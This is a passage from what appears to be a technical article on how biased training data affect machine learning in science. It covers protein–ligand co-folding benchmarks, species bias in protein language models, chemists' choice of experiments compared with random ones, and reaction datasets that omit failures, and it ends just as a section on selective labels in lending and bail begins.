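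Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether more data helps by comparing Boltz-1 with its successor, Boltz-2, whose training data extend to June 2023 and include more than 25,000 additional PDB entries. They used structures released after that date and measured similarity separately against each model's training data. The additional entries moved many test cases into the high-similarity bins, but Boltz-2 showed no clear improvement within the low-similarity bins. Few cases remained in those bins, so the comparison could have missed a small gain.

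A model can therefore improve its overall score without getting better at unfamiliar complexes. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of familiar complexes and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 60 percent of the test set is familiar, it scores 60 percent. If new training data make 80 percent of the same test set familiar, it scores 70 percent with both success rates unchanged. Anyone who knows the success rate in each bin can instead weight those rates by the mix expected in a particular project, as pollsters weight groups of voters in post-stratification.

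Škrinjar and colleagues propose adding structures that drug companies have kept private and determining new ones in large, planned programmes. The Boltz-2 comparison suggests that the choice of targets will matter more than the number of structures.

### Hundreds of new ligands for one familiar protein

Results from a real drug project look much better for co-folding. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tests three co-folding models on Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that the researchers had spent years developing drugs against. They had unpublished crystal structures of Mac1 with 551 different ligands, 489 of them clear enough for a comparison. They gave the models the protein's sequence and the ligands' formulas, and also ran DOCK3.7, a docking program, on a Mac1 structure from earlier in the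 project.

AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 Å of the true position. Boltz-2 did so for 53 percent and DOCK3.7 for 40 percent. Most of the ligands were chemically quite different from any Mac1 ligand published before the models' training cutoffs, and AlphaFold 3 was no less accurate on these than on the more similar ones. Some of its best predictions, with errors below 1 Å, were for ligands with little resemblance to the earlier ones. Boltz-2's poor result is also hard to explain by memorisation alone, since its later cutoff could have given it more Mac1 structures to learn from.

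The two studies measured similarity differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Runs N' Poses. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical formulas of the ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues compared ligands in their bound positions, along with the pockets around them, and found examples of ligands with dissimilar formulas that bind in nearly the same way. All the Mac1 ligands bind in the same site, many form the same few contacts with the protein, and up to 326 ligand structures from the project were public before the cutoffs. A new ligand could therefore have an unfamiliar formula and still bind in a familiar way. If so, most of the Mac1 ligands would belong in the higher bins of Runs N' Poses, where the models also do well. Scoring them with the measure from Runs N' Poses would show whether they do belong there.

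The errors fit this explanation. In 39 of the structures, Mac1 had changed shape in one of two known ways to accommodate the ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted the change in only 4 of them, but still often placed the ligand correctly. With the wrong pocket shape, that would be hard for a method that calculated the pose from physical forces, but not for one that had learned the usual contacts. Kim and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and say that the many earlier Mac1 structures may have inflated the success rate.

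The 489 ligands are also far from independent, since they share one protein and fall into four main chemical families. They are good evidence that co-folding can help chemists improve ligands for a well-studied protein, which is a large part of drug development. But the study is closer to one example than 489 as a test of performance on unfamiliar proteins.

Fonteyne, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, compared docking and co-folding programs on complexes of proteins with peptides. Co-folding was more accurate on complexes related to those in the training data, but HADDOCK, a docking program, was more accurate on the rest. The independent test set had only 57 complexes, so the group with no related training examples was small, and the docking programs had information about where the peptide binds.

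Kim and colleagues also tested the models on a task that comes earlier in a drug project, separating molecules that bind from those that don't. They used three previous searches in which docking had picked candidates from libraries of 138 million to 1.7 billion molecules and chemists had then tested hundreds of the candidates. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, which would be 50 for guessing.

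| Target | Molecules tested | Binders | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 predicted strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 201 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 56.1 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 71 | about 71 | 46.4 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 60.5 |

AlphaFold 3 had done very well on Mac1 but was close to guessing on two of the three targets. The molecules were much more varied than the Mac1 ligands and less like anything in the PDB, and most of them did not bind. Crystal structures include hardly any failed ligands, so a model that learns poses from them has little basis for recognising one. The test is also hard for AlphaFold 3 because its confidence score estimates whether a pose is accurate, not whether the molecule binds. The candidates came from docking searches, which Kim and colleagues consider an unfair advantage for docking, although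 the searches also included some molecules with mediocre docking scores.

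## Protein sequence databases that over-represent some species

Public databases hold almost a thousand times as many protein sequences as protein structures. Protein language models learn from these sequences without labels. They estimate how probable a sequence is, and biologists use that estimate as a guide to how well the protein works. Sampling some species more than others directly changes the estimate, even where it would do a classifier little harm.

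### How the databases grow

For most of its history UniProt, the main public collection of protein sequences, took in every protein sequence that researchers deposited in the public DNA archives. In May 2024 the archives held 2.4 billion DNA sequences. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that most of these closely matched others, because laboratories had sequenced the same organism many times or sequenced its close relatives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, they sequenced nearly the same viral genome from many patients. UniProt's staff had begun to filter out such copies, but the database still had about 246 million protein records in 2024.

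Researchers mostly sequence organisms that they already study or that make people ill. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* (2025) lists human-related sequences, disease-causing microbes and model organisms as over-represented. Model organisms are species that laboratories routinely work with, such as mice, fruit flies and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The curators of Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt whose entries are checked by hand, also concentrate on publications about humans and model organisms.

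### Scoring a protein by its likelihood

A protein language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of a sequence of amino acids, much as a text model does for words. During training it predicts amino acids that the developers have hidden, or predicts each one from those before it. In the second case, the log-likelihood of a whole protein x is

log p(x) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

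Models trained on hidden amino acids give a similar score if the user hides each position in turn and adds up the logarithms.

The score of a single mutation compares two amino acids at the same position:

score = log p(mutant | rest of sequence) − log p(original | rest of sequence).

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40 percent and the mutant 2 percent, the score is ln(0.02/0.40), or −3.0, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. A positive score suggests an improvement. *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design* uses this score to help choose which enzyme variants to make. Biologists call the method zero-shot because it needs no measurements of the protein. It works to some extent because natural selection has removed most variants that fold badly or do nothing useful. Protein designers use the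 same idea when they start from a natural protein and keep mutations that raise its likelihood.

### Why over-sampling changes the score

If researchers select sequences by species, a model trained on them learns

P(x | s=1) = P(x) · P(s=1 | x) / P(s=1).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a sequence's score is log P(x) plus log P(s=1 | x), minus a constant. The selection term cancels in a classifier's estimate of P(y | x) but remains in this score, so sequences score higher just because researchers collected them more often.

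Suppose two versions of an enzyme, A and B, are equally common in nature and each pass 90 percent of activity tests. A comes from a laboratory bacterium and appears 1,000 times in the database, while B appears 100 times. A classifier trained on the test results would estimate a 90 percent pass rate for both, with less precision for B. A language model that fitted the database perfectly would give A ten times the probability of B. If a mutation's score is the natural log of the new version's probability divided by the old version's, changing B into A would score ln 10, or +2.3, without improving the enzyme. If a third version, C, worked better than A but appeared only 50 times, changing A into C would score −3.0 and so appear harmful.

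An unbiased database is hard to define. A random sample of living cells would consist almost entirely of microbes, and a random sample of species would include many insects. Both would also reflect which ancestors happened to leave many descendants. *From Likelihood to Fitness* (2025) notes that this shared ancestry affects a model's likelihoods, as do fitness and uneven sampling. Correcting the sampling would therefore remove only one reason that likelihood differs from fitness.

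### Likelihoods of the same protein in different species

Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt measured the species effect in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* (2024). They compared orthologs, versions of a protein that different species inherited from a common ancestor and that usually still do the same job. They scored 7,545 sequences, covering 203 kinds of protein from 133 species, with eight models from two families, Progen2 and ESM2. Ding gives a fuller account in a doctoral thesis, *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning* (2024).

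Fruit fly proteins had higher likelihoods than the same proteins in a roundworm 92 percent of the time, although there is no biological reason for one species to have better versions of nearly every protein. For the largest Progen2 model, the kind of protein explained 42 percent of the variance in likelihood, and adding the species raised this to 81 percent. Species therefore explained 67 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 32 percent for the largest ESM2 model.

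Most species have only some of the 203 proteins on record, so comparing their average likelihoods would be unfair. Ding and Steinhardt instead used the Elo system, which rates chess players. Each protein that two species share counts as a match, and the species with the higher likelihood wins. A species rated D points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With the largest Progen2 model, the species at the 75th percentile was 510 Elo points above the one at the 25th, so it should win 95 percent of their matches. With the largest ESM2 model, the gap was 220 points, for an expected win rate of nearly 80 percent. Elo ratings ignore the margin of victory, so they measure how consistent the bias is, not how much likelihood it adds.

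The number of Swiss-Prot sequences from each species explained little of this. Its rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.22 for Progen2 and 0.26 for ESM2, because many species with few sequences of their own had high ratings. They often had a well-studied relative, and a model that has learned mouse proteins has learned much about rat proteins too. Ding and Steinhardt therefore credited each species i with part of its relatives' sequences:

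effective countᵢ = Σⱼ nⱼ · e^(−d(i,j)/α).

Here nⱼ is the number of sequences from species j, d(i,j) is the time since species i and j last shared an ancestor, and α determines how quickly a relative's contribution shrinks as that time increases. If α is 100 million years, and a species with 100 sequences has one relative that has 10,000 and diverged from it 100 million years ago, the species has an effective count of 100 + 10,000 × 0.37, or about 3,800.

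The correlations rose to 0.73 for Progen2 and 0.61 for ESM2. The researchers could choose α, but one adjustable number is unlikely to produce so large an improvement across 133 species. Retraining the same model on rebalanced data would give stronger proof that sampling causes the bias, but they did not do this.

ESM2's developers had already tried to limit over-sampling. They drew from a version of the database with one representative for each group of sequences that are at least 50 percent identical, then trained on the representative or a close match. Ding and Steinhardt think the bias remained because UniProt favours well-annotated sequences and model organisms when it chooses representatives.

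### Designs that lose heat and salt tolerance

To see what the bias does to design, Ding and Steinhardt ran a program that started from a natural protein and proposed mutations for 10,000 steps. The program sampled sequences with probability proportional to

e^(λf(x)),

where f(x) is the log-likelihood from the largest Progen2 model and λ was 1. It rejected any sequence whose closest match in a database search was no longer the same protein. Under this rule, if A has ten times the likelihood of B, it is ten times as likely to be the final design. With λ = 2, which favours high likelihoods more strongly, it would be 100 times as likely.

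The designs drifted towards the sequences of highly rated species, and designs that started from low-rated species drifted furthest. Many of the lowest-rated species are extremophiles, microbes adapted to conditions such as high temperature or salinity, and industry values their proteins for those adaptations.

To test heat tolerance, Ding and Steinhardt redesigned 13 proteins, starting from the versions found in heat-loving species. The predicted melting temperature, at which a protein loses its folded shape, fell in 63 percent of the designs, and in a third of those it fell by more than 20 °C. To test salt tolerance, they redesigned 18 proteins from salt-loving species. Such proteins are unusually acidic, which gives them a low isoelectric point, the pH at which a protein has no net charge. The calculated isoelectric point rose in 83 percent of the designs, suggesting that those designs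 tolerated salt less well.

The losses are predictions, because nobody made these proteins in a laboratory. As a partial check, Ding and Steinhardt found that many designs were more than 90 percent identical to the mammalian versions, which tolerate heat and salt less well in experiments. A harder objection is that almost any extensive change might make an exceptionally heat-stable protein less stable, regardless of the model's species bias.

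Ding and Steinhardt tried to correct for this over-representation. They assumed that all natural versions of a protein should have the same likelihood, equal to the highest that any of them receives. They trained a small model to predict how far a sequence falls short of that likelihood, and added the predicted shortfall to its score. On proteins and species that the small model had not seen, the rating gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles fell from 473 points to 161.

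| Score used for design | Average change in melting temperature | Average change in isoelectric point |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −26.3 °C | +3.25 |
| Corrected by nearest neighbours | −18.4 °C | +2.74 |
| Corrected by random forest (many decision trees) | −19.8 °C | +1.06 |

The smaller losses suggest that the species bias caused part of the damage. The rest could come from an incomplete correction or from the fragility of unusual proteins. The sizes of the losses are also uncertain, because an average of 26 °C doesn't fit the earlier result. If only a fifth of the designs lost more than 20 °C, they would have had to lose at least 85 °C on average, so the table probably describes a different set of designs.

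The correction also erases real differences between natural versions of a protein along with the spurious ones. A designer may sometimes want the bias. For example, antibody drugs often come from animals and can provoke an immune response in people, and Ding suggests testing whether these models could make them more like human antibodies.

### Weighting sequences by their number of relatives

Biologists had dealt with over-sampling before language models existed. They built a separate statistical model for each protein family from an alignment, a table with one row per sequence and one column per position. Baldassi, Zamparo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families*, used such models to infer which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein, and reweighted the sequences to compensate for sampling bias. The usual weight is

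wᵢ = 1 / (number of sequences at least 80 percent identical to sequence i, including i itself).

The sum of the weights is the effective number of sequences, N_eff. Unlike the importance weights in earlier sections, these weights don't require selection probabilities. The method instead uses clusters of similar sequences in the sample as a sign of over-sampling.

An alignment might contain eight nearly identical sequences from strains of *E. coli*, one from *Salmonella* that is 85 percent identical to each of them, and one from a heat-loving microbe that is 40 percent identical to the rest. The nine *E. coli* and *Salmonella* sequences each have nine close relatives, counting themselves, so each gets a weight of 1/9. The heat-loving microbe gets a weight of 1, so N_eff is 2. If only this microbe has the amino acid isoleucine at some position, weighting raises the estimated frequency of isoleucine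 there from 10 to 50 percent. Raising the threshold to 90 percent would make *Salmonella* count separately, which would increase N_eff to 3 and lower the estimate to 33 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which cannot be derived from the data.

The method also fails at the scale of single mutations. If versions A and B of the enzyme differ by one amino acid, all 1,100 copies are close relatives, so each gets a weight of 1/1,100 and A still counts ten times as much as B. The weights correct the balance between distant groups but not within a cluster of close relatives.

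Giving similar sequences less weight, to correct for over-represented species, can also discard real evidence. Some proteins hardly tolerate any change, so even distantly related species have nearly the same sequence. That similarity shows which amino acids matter, but the weighting formula treats it like repeated sequencing of one strain.

Reweighting cannot make up for sequences that nobody has collected. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, cite an estimate of up to a trillion microbial species, most of them never sequenced. If the database had no sequence from the heat-loving microbe or its relatives, the estimated frequency of isoleucine would be zero under any weighting.

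Computing the weights requires comparing every pair of sequences. This was manageable for the 50 families that Baldassi and colleagues studied, which averaged about 33,000 sequences, or about 530 million pairs, each. All of UniProt in 2024 would have required about 30 quadrillion comparisons. Developers of general language models use faster clustering methods instead.

### Whether larger models and databases help

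A larger model can fit its training distribution more closely, including the effects of uneven sampling. In Ding and Steinhardt's comparison, species explained 26 percent of the variance that protein type did not explain for the ESM2 model with 650 million parameters, and 32 percent for the versions with 3 billion and 15 billion.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou et al., 2025) found that the two smaller of these ESM2 models predicted the effects of mutations better than the largest. Accuracy was highest for proteins with moderate likelihoods and fell at both extremes. A very low likelihood suggests that the model has not learned the protein's family. When the likelihood is very high, the model may not be able to rank mutations reliably. For example, if it assigns 99.9 percent probability to the original amino acid, only 0.1 percent is left to divide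 among the 19 alternatives.

Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, describe a finding by Gordon and colleagues that further training a protein language model on unlabelled sequences can worsen its predictions for proteins to which it already assigns high likelihoods. Gordon and colleagues recommend such training only for proteins with low likelihoods.

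Repetition within a sequence can also inflate likelihoods, as uneven sampling does. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) gave ESM2 random sequences, each written twice in a row. ESM2 predicted every amino acid with near certainty because it could look each one up in the other copy.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger databases produce better models. Spinner and colleagues tested 14 versions of a model called AMPLIFY, each trained on the UniProt sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. They compared the likelihoods each version assigned to mutated proteins with 213 sets of laboratory measurements. The average rank correlation improved unevenly, dropped between 2018 and 2021, and reached 0.38 in the best year. Later databases tended to improve predictions for proteins with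 many known relatives, but predictions for those with few improved less or got worse. For β-lactamase, a much-studied *E. coli* enzyme that breaks down penicillin, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. Over the same period, new database entries increasingly resembled existing ones.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, the point at which more data stops helping. But AMPLIFY's developers trained only one model for each year, so chance could account for some of the variation between years. Laboratory measurements helped much more than extra sequences. A simple regression trained on a tenth of the measurements in each set reached a correlation of 0.52, though the measurements were split randomly, so its training data included other mutations at the same positions as the test cases.

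*A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) suggests that better use of existing sequences can narrow the gap. Its method combines a language model with alignments of related proteins, a correction for background effects and information about structure. It raised the correlation by 0.055 for proteins with few known relatives and by 0.064 for viral proteins, but by only 0.011 for proteins with many relatives. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three additions, so the alignments may account for only part of the gain.

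UniProt is now reducing its redundancy by keeping mainly reference proteomes, which are sets of proteins each selected to represent a species. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted 126 million entries that left the main database in 2025 and another 59 million due to leave in 2026. The reduction removes many copies from heavily sequenced species, although *E. coli* still had nine reference proteomes in May 2026.

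The cuts affect some groups more than others. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder classed 62.5 percent of the entries from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) as retained, compared with 32.2 percent for bacteria, 22.6 percent for archaea and 12.5 percent for viruses. All seven heat-loving species in Ding and Steinhardt's study are archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. By these counts, the archaeal share of the database falls from 2.1 to 1.1 percent. Archaea that nobody has grown in a laboratory lose the most, in some cases every entry. Their sequences remain in a separate UniProt archive, so developers can still train on them.

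## Chemistry experiments chosen by people compared with random ones

Chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania ran several hundred random experiments on one kind of crystal and compared them with experiments that people had chosen. The random experiments showed what the data would look like without human selection, which nobody knows for the protein databases. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports that popular ingredients worked no better than neglected ones and that random experiments made better training data, although the second finding depends on what the model is for.

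### What chemists chose

The crystals are metal oxides that form around amines, which are organic molecules containing nitrogen. To try to grow them, a chemist heats the ingredients in water in a sealed vessel. Different amines produce different structures, so chemists looking for new materials should try many of them.

Journals require authors to deposit crystal structures in a public database, which held 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines (17 percent) appeared in 79 percent of the structures, a concentration similar to that of the favourite proteins in the Protein Data Bank. The laboratory's own notebooks were similarly lopsided. Over three years, three students had tried 557 times to make vanadium borates, one family of these crystals, nearly always at pH 8, following an earlier publication.

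Jia and colleagues found no significant difference in price among 55 amines, all available from major suppliers, so price does not appear to explain why some were more popular. The popular amines might instead have crystallized more readily, which the team had to run experiments to find out.

### The random experiments

The 55 amines were 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that did not appear in the database. Jia and colleagues generated ten random reactions for each amine and carried out 548 of them. Every reaction used the same amounts of boric acid, vanadium salt and water, and was heated at 90 °C for 24 hours. Only the pH and the amount of amine varied.

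The researchers drew the pH and the amount of amine from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly. The pH ranged from 1 to 8.49 with a peak at 8, and they rounded it to a whole number. The amount of amine ranged from 0.5 to 10 millimoles with a peak at 5. The limits excluded conditions that could not work, such as more amine than would dissolve. The reactions were therefore random variations around the chemists' usual recipe. On average, a fifth of such reactions have a pH of 8 and nearly two-fifths have a pH of 5 or less.

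Students scored each result from 1 (no solid) to 4 (single crystals larger than about 0.01 mm) without knowing which amines were popular. Only a 4 counted as a success. Of the 27 popular amines, 17 (63 percent) succeeded at least once in their ten reactions, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). If popularity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 26 percent of the time.

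With 55 amines, the gap has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the popular amines could still have a success rate up to 12 points higher. They might also have a larger advantage with metals other than vanadium. But the database has an average of 56 structures for each of the 70 most common amines and three for each of the rest, and a modest difference in success rates could not explain that imbalance. The habit of working at pH 8 had more justification, because a higher pH improved the chance of success, although crystals formed over a wide pH range.

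### Training on each kind of data

To compare the two kinds of training data, Jia and colleagues kept only reactions with the 37 amines that both collections included. This left 467 human-chosen reactions and 370 random ones, and both sets included failures. The test set had 110 new reactions, with ten random sets of conditions for each of 11 amines that were in neither training set.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy and AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The published values are consistent with AUCs calculated from yes-or-no predictions. For such predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the classifier labelled correctly.

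| Classifier | Accuracy, human-chosen data | Accuracy, random data | AUC, human-chosen data | AUC, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44% | 59% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 2 nearest neighbours | 69% | 71% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 51% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Support vector machine | 53% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Decision tree | 50% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 51% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
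| Naive Bayes | 63% | 57% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Jia and colleagues compared the best classifier from each training set. The classifier trained on human-chosen data had an accuracy of 69 percent and an AUC of 0.64, while the one trained on random data had an accuracy of 79 percent and an AUC of 0.80. The human-data model identified 46 percent of the successful reactions, and the random-data model identified 85 percent. Seven of the 11 test amines could form crystals under at least one of the tested conditions. The random-data model identified a successful reaction for all seven, while the human-data model missed two.

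The supplementary tables by Jia and colleagues make the 10-point gap in accuracy look less reliable. Of the 110 test reactions, 69 failed, so a model that always predicted failure would be right 63 percent of the time, and ten of the 14 models did worse than that. Choosing the best of seven classifiers by their scores on the test set inflates the results for both training sets. The gap amounts to 11 reactions, and reactions with the same amine are not independent. When the nearest-neighbour classifier used two neighbours instead of five, the training sets gave almost equal results, and each model found 19 of the 41 successes. The random data gave a higher AUC with six of the seven classifiers, though in two cases by only 0.01. Random data were probably better for this test, but by an uncertain amount.

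The best human-data model also predicted fewer successes, 31 of the test reactions compared with 52 for the best random-data model. Jia and colleagues connect this to loss aversion among chemists. A simpler explanation is that the human-data model classified each reaction by its two nearest neighbours, which can disagree. If the software counts a tie as a failure, the model predicts success only when both neighbours succeeded. A two-neighbour model trained on the random data predicted similarly few successes.

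### Reactions on which the models disagreed

Jia and colleagues then generated 10,000 random reactions for each of the 11 test amines. The two models made the same prediction for 81 percent of them. For each amine, the researchers took the ten reactions that one model most confidently predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail, and ran them in the laboratory, which added 100 reactions.

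The human-data model made such predictions for only two amines, and did slightly better on them than the random-data model. For one amine, each model predicted eight of its ten reactions correctly. For the other, the human-data model predicted eight correctly and the random-data model four.

For six other amines, the random-data model predicted some successes that the human-data model did not, but never the reverse. Of the ten such reactions tested for each amine, 1, 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 succeeded, or 43 percent overall. This is little better than the 37 percent success rate in the original test reactions, but the human-data model would have rejected all 60 reactions, including the 26 that worked. A chemist looking for new crystals loses little by running a reaction that fails but may miss a new material by skipping one that works, so the model that predicts success more often is more useful.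 The human-data model might gain some of this advantage if it required less evidence to predict success.

### What the test set represents

The 110 test reactions came from the same random procedure as the random training set. For the random-data model, only the amines were new. For the human-data model, there was also covariate shift, because almost all of its training reactions were at pH 8 and most of the test reactions had a lower pH. Jia and colleagues measured the distances between reactions and found that the random training set was closer to the test set. They took this as a sign that it generalises better, but two samples from the same distribution should be close anyway.

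Models trained on the human-chosen reactions might have outperformed those trained on the random ones if chemists had also chosen the test reactions. About 70 of the 370 random training reactions would have had a pH of 8, compared with nearly all of the 467 human-chosen ones. A chemist who intends to stay at pH 8 would therefore have about six times as many relevant examples in the human-chosen data. Jia and colleagues did not run this test, so their result does not show which data are better for routine work.

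The random test set is the right one for discovery, because the target population is then the whole range of conditions under which crystals might form. The human-chosen data hardly cover that range, and weighting can't correct this lack of overlap. For example, pH was one of the five most informative inputs in the random data but was not among the top 20 in the human data, where it hardly varied and so couldn't explain differences in the results.

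Weighting can, however, adapt the random data to routine work. The random reactions cover the whole range with known probabilities, so a researcher could give those near pH 8 more weight, though this would reduce the effective sample size. Random data can therefore serve several target populations, which seems a stronger argument for them than the ten-point gap in accuracy.

Good results on designed experiments may not carry over to everyday chemistry, though. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a deep-learning model that predicts reaction yields (the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum). The model did well on data from systematic, automated experiments but surprisingly poorly on a drug company's historical records.

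### Failures that journals don't publish

The Haverford notebooks include failures as well as successes, but journals publish mostly successes, so whether a reaction appears in the literature also depends on its label. If 40 percent of attempted reactions work, and chemists publish half of the successes and 1 percent of the failures, then 97 percent of published reactions work, and the odds of success among them are 50 times the true odds. Someone who knew the factor of 50 could correct for it, as with the clinic's register of people with high blood pressure. If chemists publish no failures at all, no such factor exists, and a model that predicts success for every reaction fits the data perfectly.

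The same laboratory had already used its failed experiments in 2016. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the chemists collected nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work on vanadium selenites, another family of crystals, and described each by almost 300 properties. They trained a support vector machine on these reactions and used it to choose conditions for new combinations of ingredients. Its choices produced crystals 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the researchers' choices. Because this compares a model with chemists, it doesn't show how much the failures helped. An abstract for a later talk on the work, *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* (2021), adds that models became overconfident without the failures.

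Unpublished failures may greatly outnumber published successes. Wenhao Sun, who helped extract tens of thousands of recipes for inorganic materials from journal articles, learned from experimenters that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) conclude that models trained on these recipes mostly learned how chemists think.

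One example is YBCO, a well-known superconductor containing barium. Of 237 recipes in its chemical family, 80 percent used barium carbonate as the barium source. The carbonate normally requires many hours of baking and repeated grinding, while barium peroxide produces YBCO in 25 minutes. Sun and David think chemists chose the carbonate mainly because they were copying earlier recipes, though the peroxide is also less stable in air and so harder to weigh accurately. A model trained on these recipes would be unlikely to suggest the peroxide.

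The usual test measures agreement with published recipes, so it would not reveal the problem. One model named the published ingredients within five guesses 82 percent of the time, but the test would count a better, unpublished set as a mistake. Another model predicted heating temperatures mainly from the ingredients' melting points. Chemists already use a rule of thumb based on melting points, so the model may have learned this rule instead of the best temperature. Sun and David learned more from reading the unusual recipes by hand. Several of these combined two ingredients into an intermediate before adding the third. This led to a hypothesis about why some reactions stall, and later experiments supported it.

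Models of organic reactions also perform worse when their training data repeat the same reagent too often or leave out failed reactions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites 2022 work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues on one reaction type, in which a single reagent appeared in almost 45,000 of 75,600 recorded reactions. Reproducing that concentration in the training data raised the prediction error by about 30 percent. The group also found that leaving out failed reactions harmed the models even more.

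Automated experiments record many more low yields than patents do for the same class of reaction. Part of the difference comes from the equipment. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* warns that robots handling tiny volumes can dispense the wrong amount, so some recorded failures may be reactions that would work at a normal scale.

### Inferring the missing failures

One way to replace the missing failures is to guess which untried reactions would fail. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) starts with known successes and a pool of reactions whose results are unknown.

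1. They hide some of the known successes in the pool as "spies".
2. They train a classifier to distinguish the remaining known successes from the pool.
3. They find a score that nearly all the spies exceed, and treat the reactions in the pool that score below it as failures.
4. They train a model of yields on the known successes and these presumed failures.

They tested this on automated experiments with known results, hiding the failures so that the data would resemble the literature. On 3,955 reactions of one type, a model trained only on successes mispredicted the yield by an average of 11.1 percentage points. Adding the presumed failures reduced the error to 6.8 points, compared with 4.0 for a model trained on all the results. On 11,328 reactions that other researchers had selected for diversity, the errors were 27.9, 12.3 and 7.05 points respectively.

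The method assumes that every successful reaction has the same chance c of being reported, whatever its ingredients. If s = 1 means that a reaction is reported, then

P(s=1 | x) = c · P(y=1 | x),

and ranking reactions by how likely they are to be reported also ranks them by how likely they are to work. In the literature, c depends on x, because chemists prefer familiar reactions. A reaction that works but is out of fashion gets a low score and may end up among the presumed failures. The 28 neglected amines in the Haverford experiments would have been at risk of this, although they crystallized at least as often as the popular ones. Boser and colleagues simulated the missing failures but not this preference, so the method may repair less of the damage in real literature.

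How much failed reactions help a model also depends on how many successful ones are available. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, trained a language model to predict reaction products. With only 22 successful reactions, ordinary training left its accuracy at 54.9 percent, no better than before. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good predictions and penalizes bad ones, raised it to 58.6 percent when 748 failures were added. With 220 successes, ordinary training without failures reached 68.5 percent, while reinforcement learning with failures reached 63.2 percent.

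The failures in that experiment were artificial. On real automated experiments, reinforcement learning gave a gain of one to three percentage points. *FREA* (2026) also used computer-generated failures to train a model that judges whether a reaction is feasible. These failures raised the model's average AUC from 0.714 to 0.752, but each figure comes from a single training run.

### Laboratories that choose differently and record everything

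Jia and colleagues recommend that chemists list all the options, set limits that exclude impossible, dangerous or unaffordable experiments, and draw at random from what remains. A bank can similarly accept a few loan applicants at random. In *Rolling the dice again*, Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two of the study's leaders, say that random choice is not necessarily the best way to collect training data, only "better than relying on humans". They have since reduced the need to choose by using a robot to run many more experiments on another family of crystals, the metal halide perovskites.

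*The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes how A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, heated every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 pairs in all, instead of choosing among them. The dataset records the successes, the pairs that did not react, and the samples that the robot could not handle. Barium carbonate and barium peroxide were each paired with the same 44 other ingredients.

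Every pair of those 46 ingredients had a selection probability of 1, so neither popularity nor success affected which pairs entered the dataset. People still chose the ingredients, partly for cost, safety and usefulness in batteries, and dropped six others that absorbed too much moisture or were hazardous. They also fixed the conditions, normally heating each pair for one hour at about two-thirds of the lower of the two melting points, which is another version of the chemists' rule of thumb. A model trained on this dataset could learn which pairs react under that rule, but not whether a different temperature would have worked better.

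## Loans and bail, where only some outcomes are observed

A refused loan has no repayment outcome, so a bank learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. Similarly, a court learns who fails to return for trial only among the defendants it released. Computer scientists call these outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which cases have them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to explain that such labels make a predictive model hard to evaluate because the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. Evaluation is hardest when the decision-makers knew relevant facts that the records leave out.

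### A reference that nobody recorded

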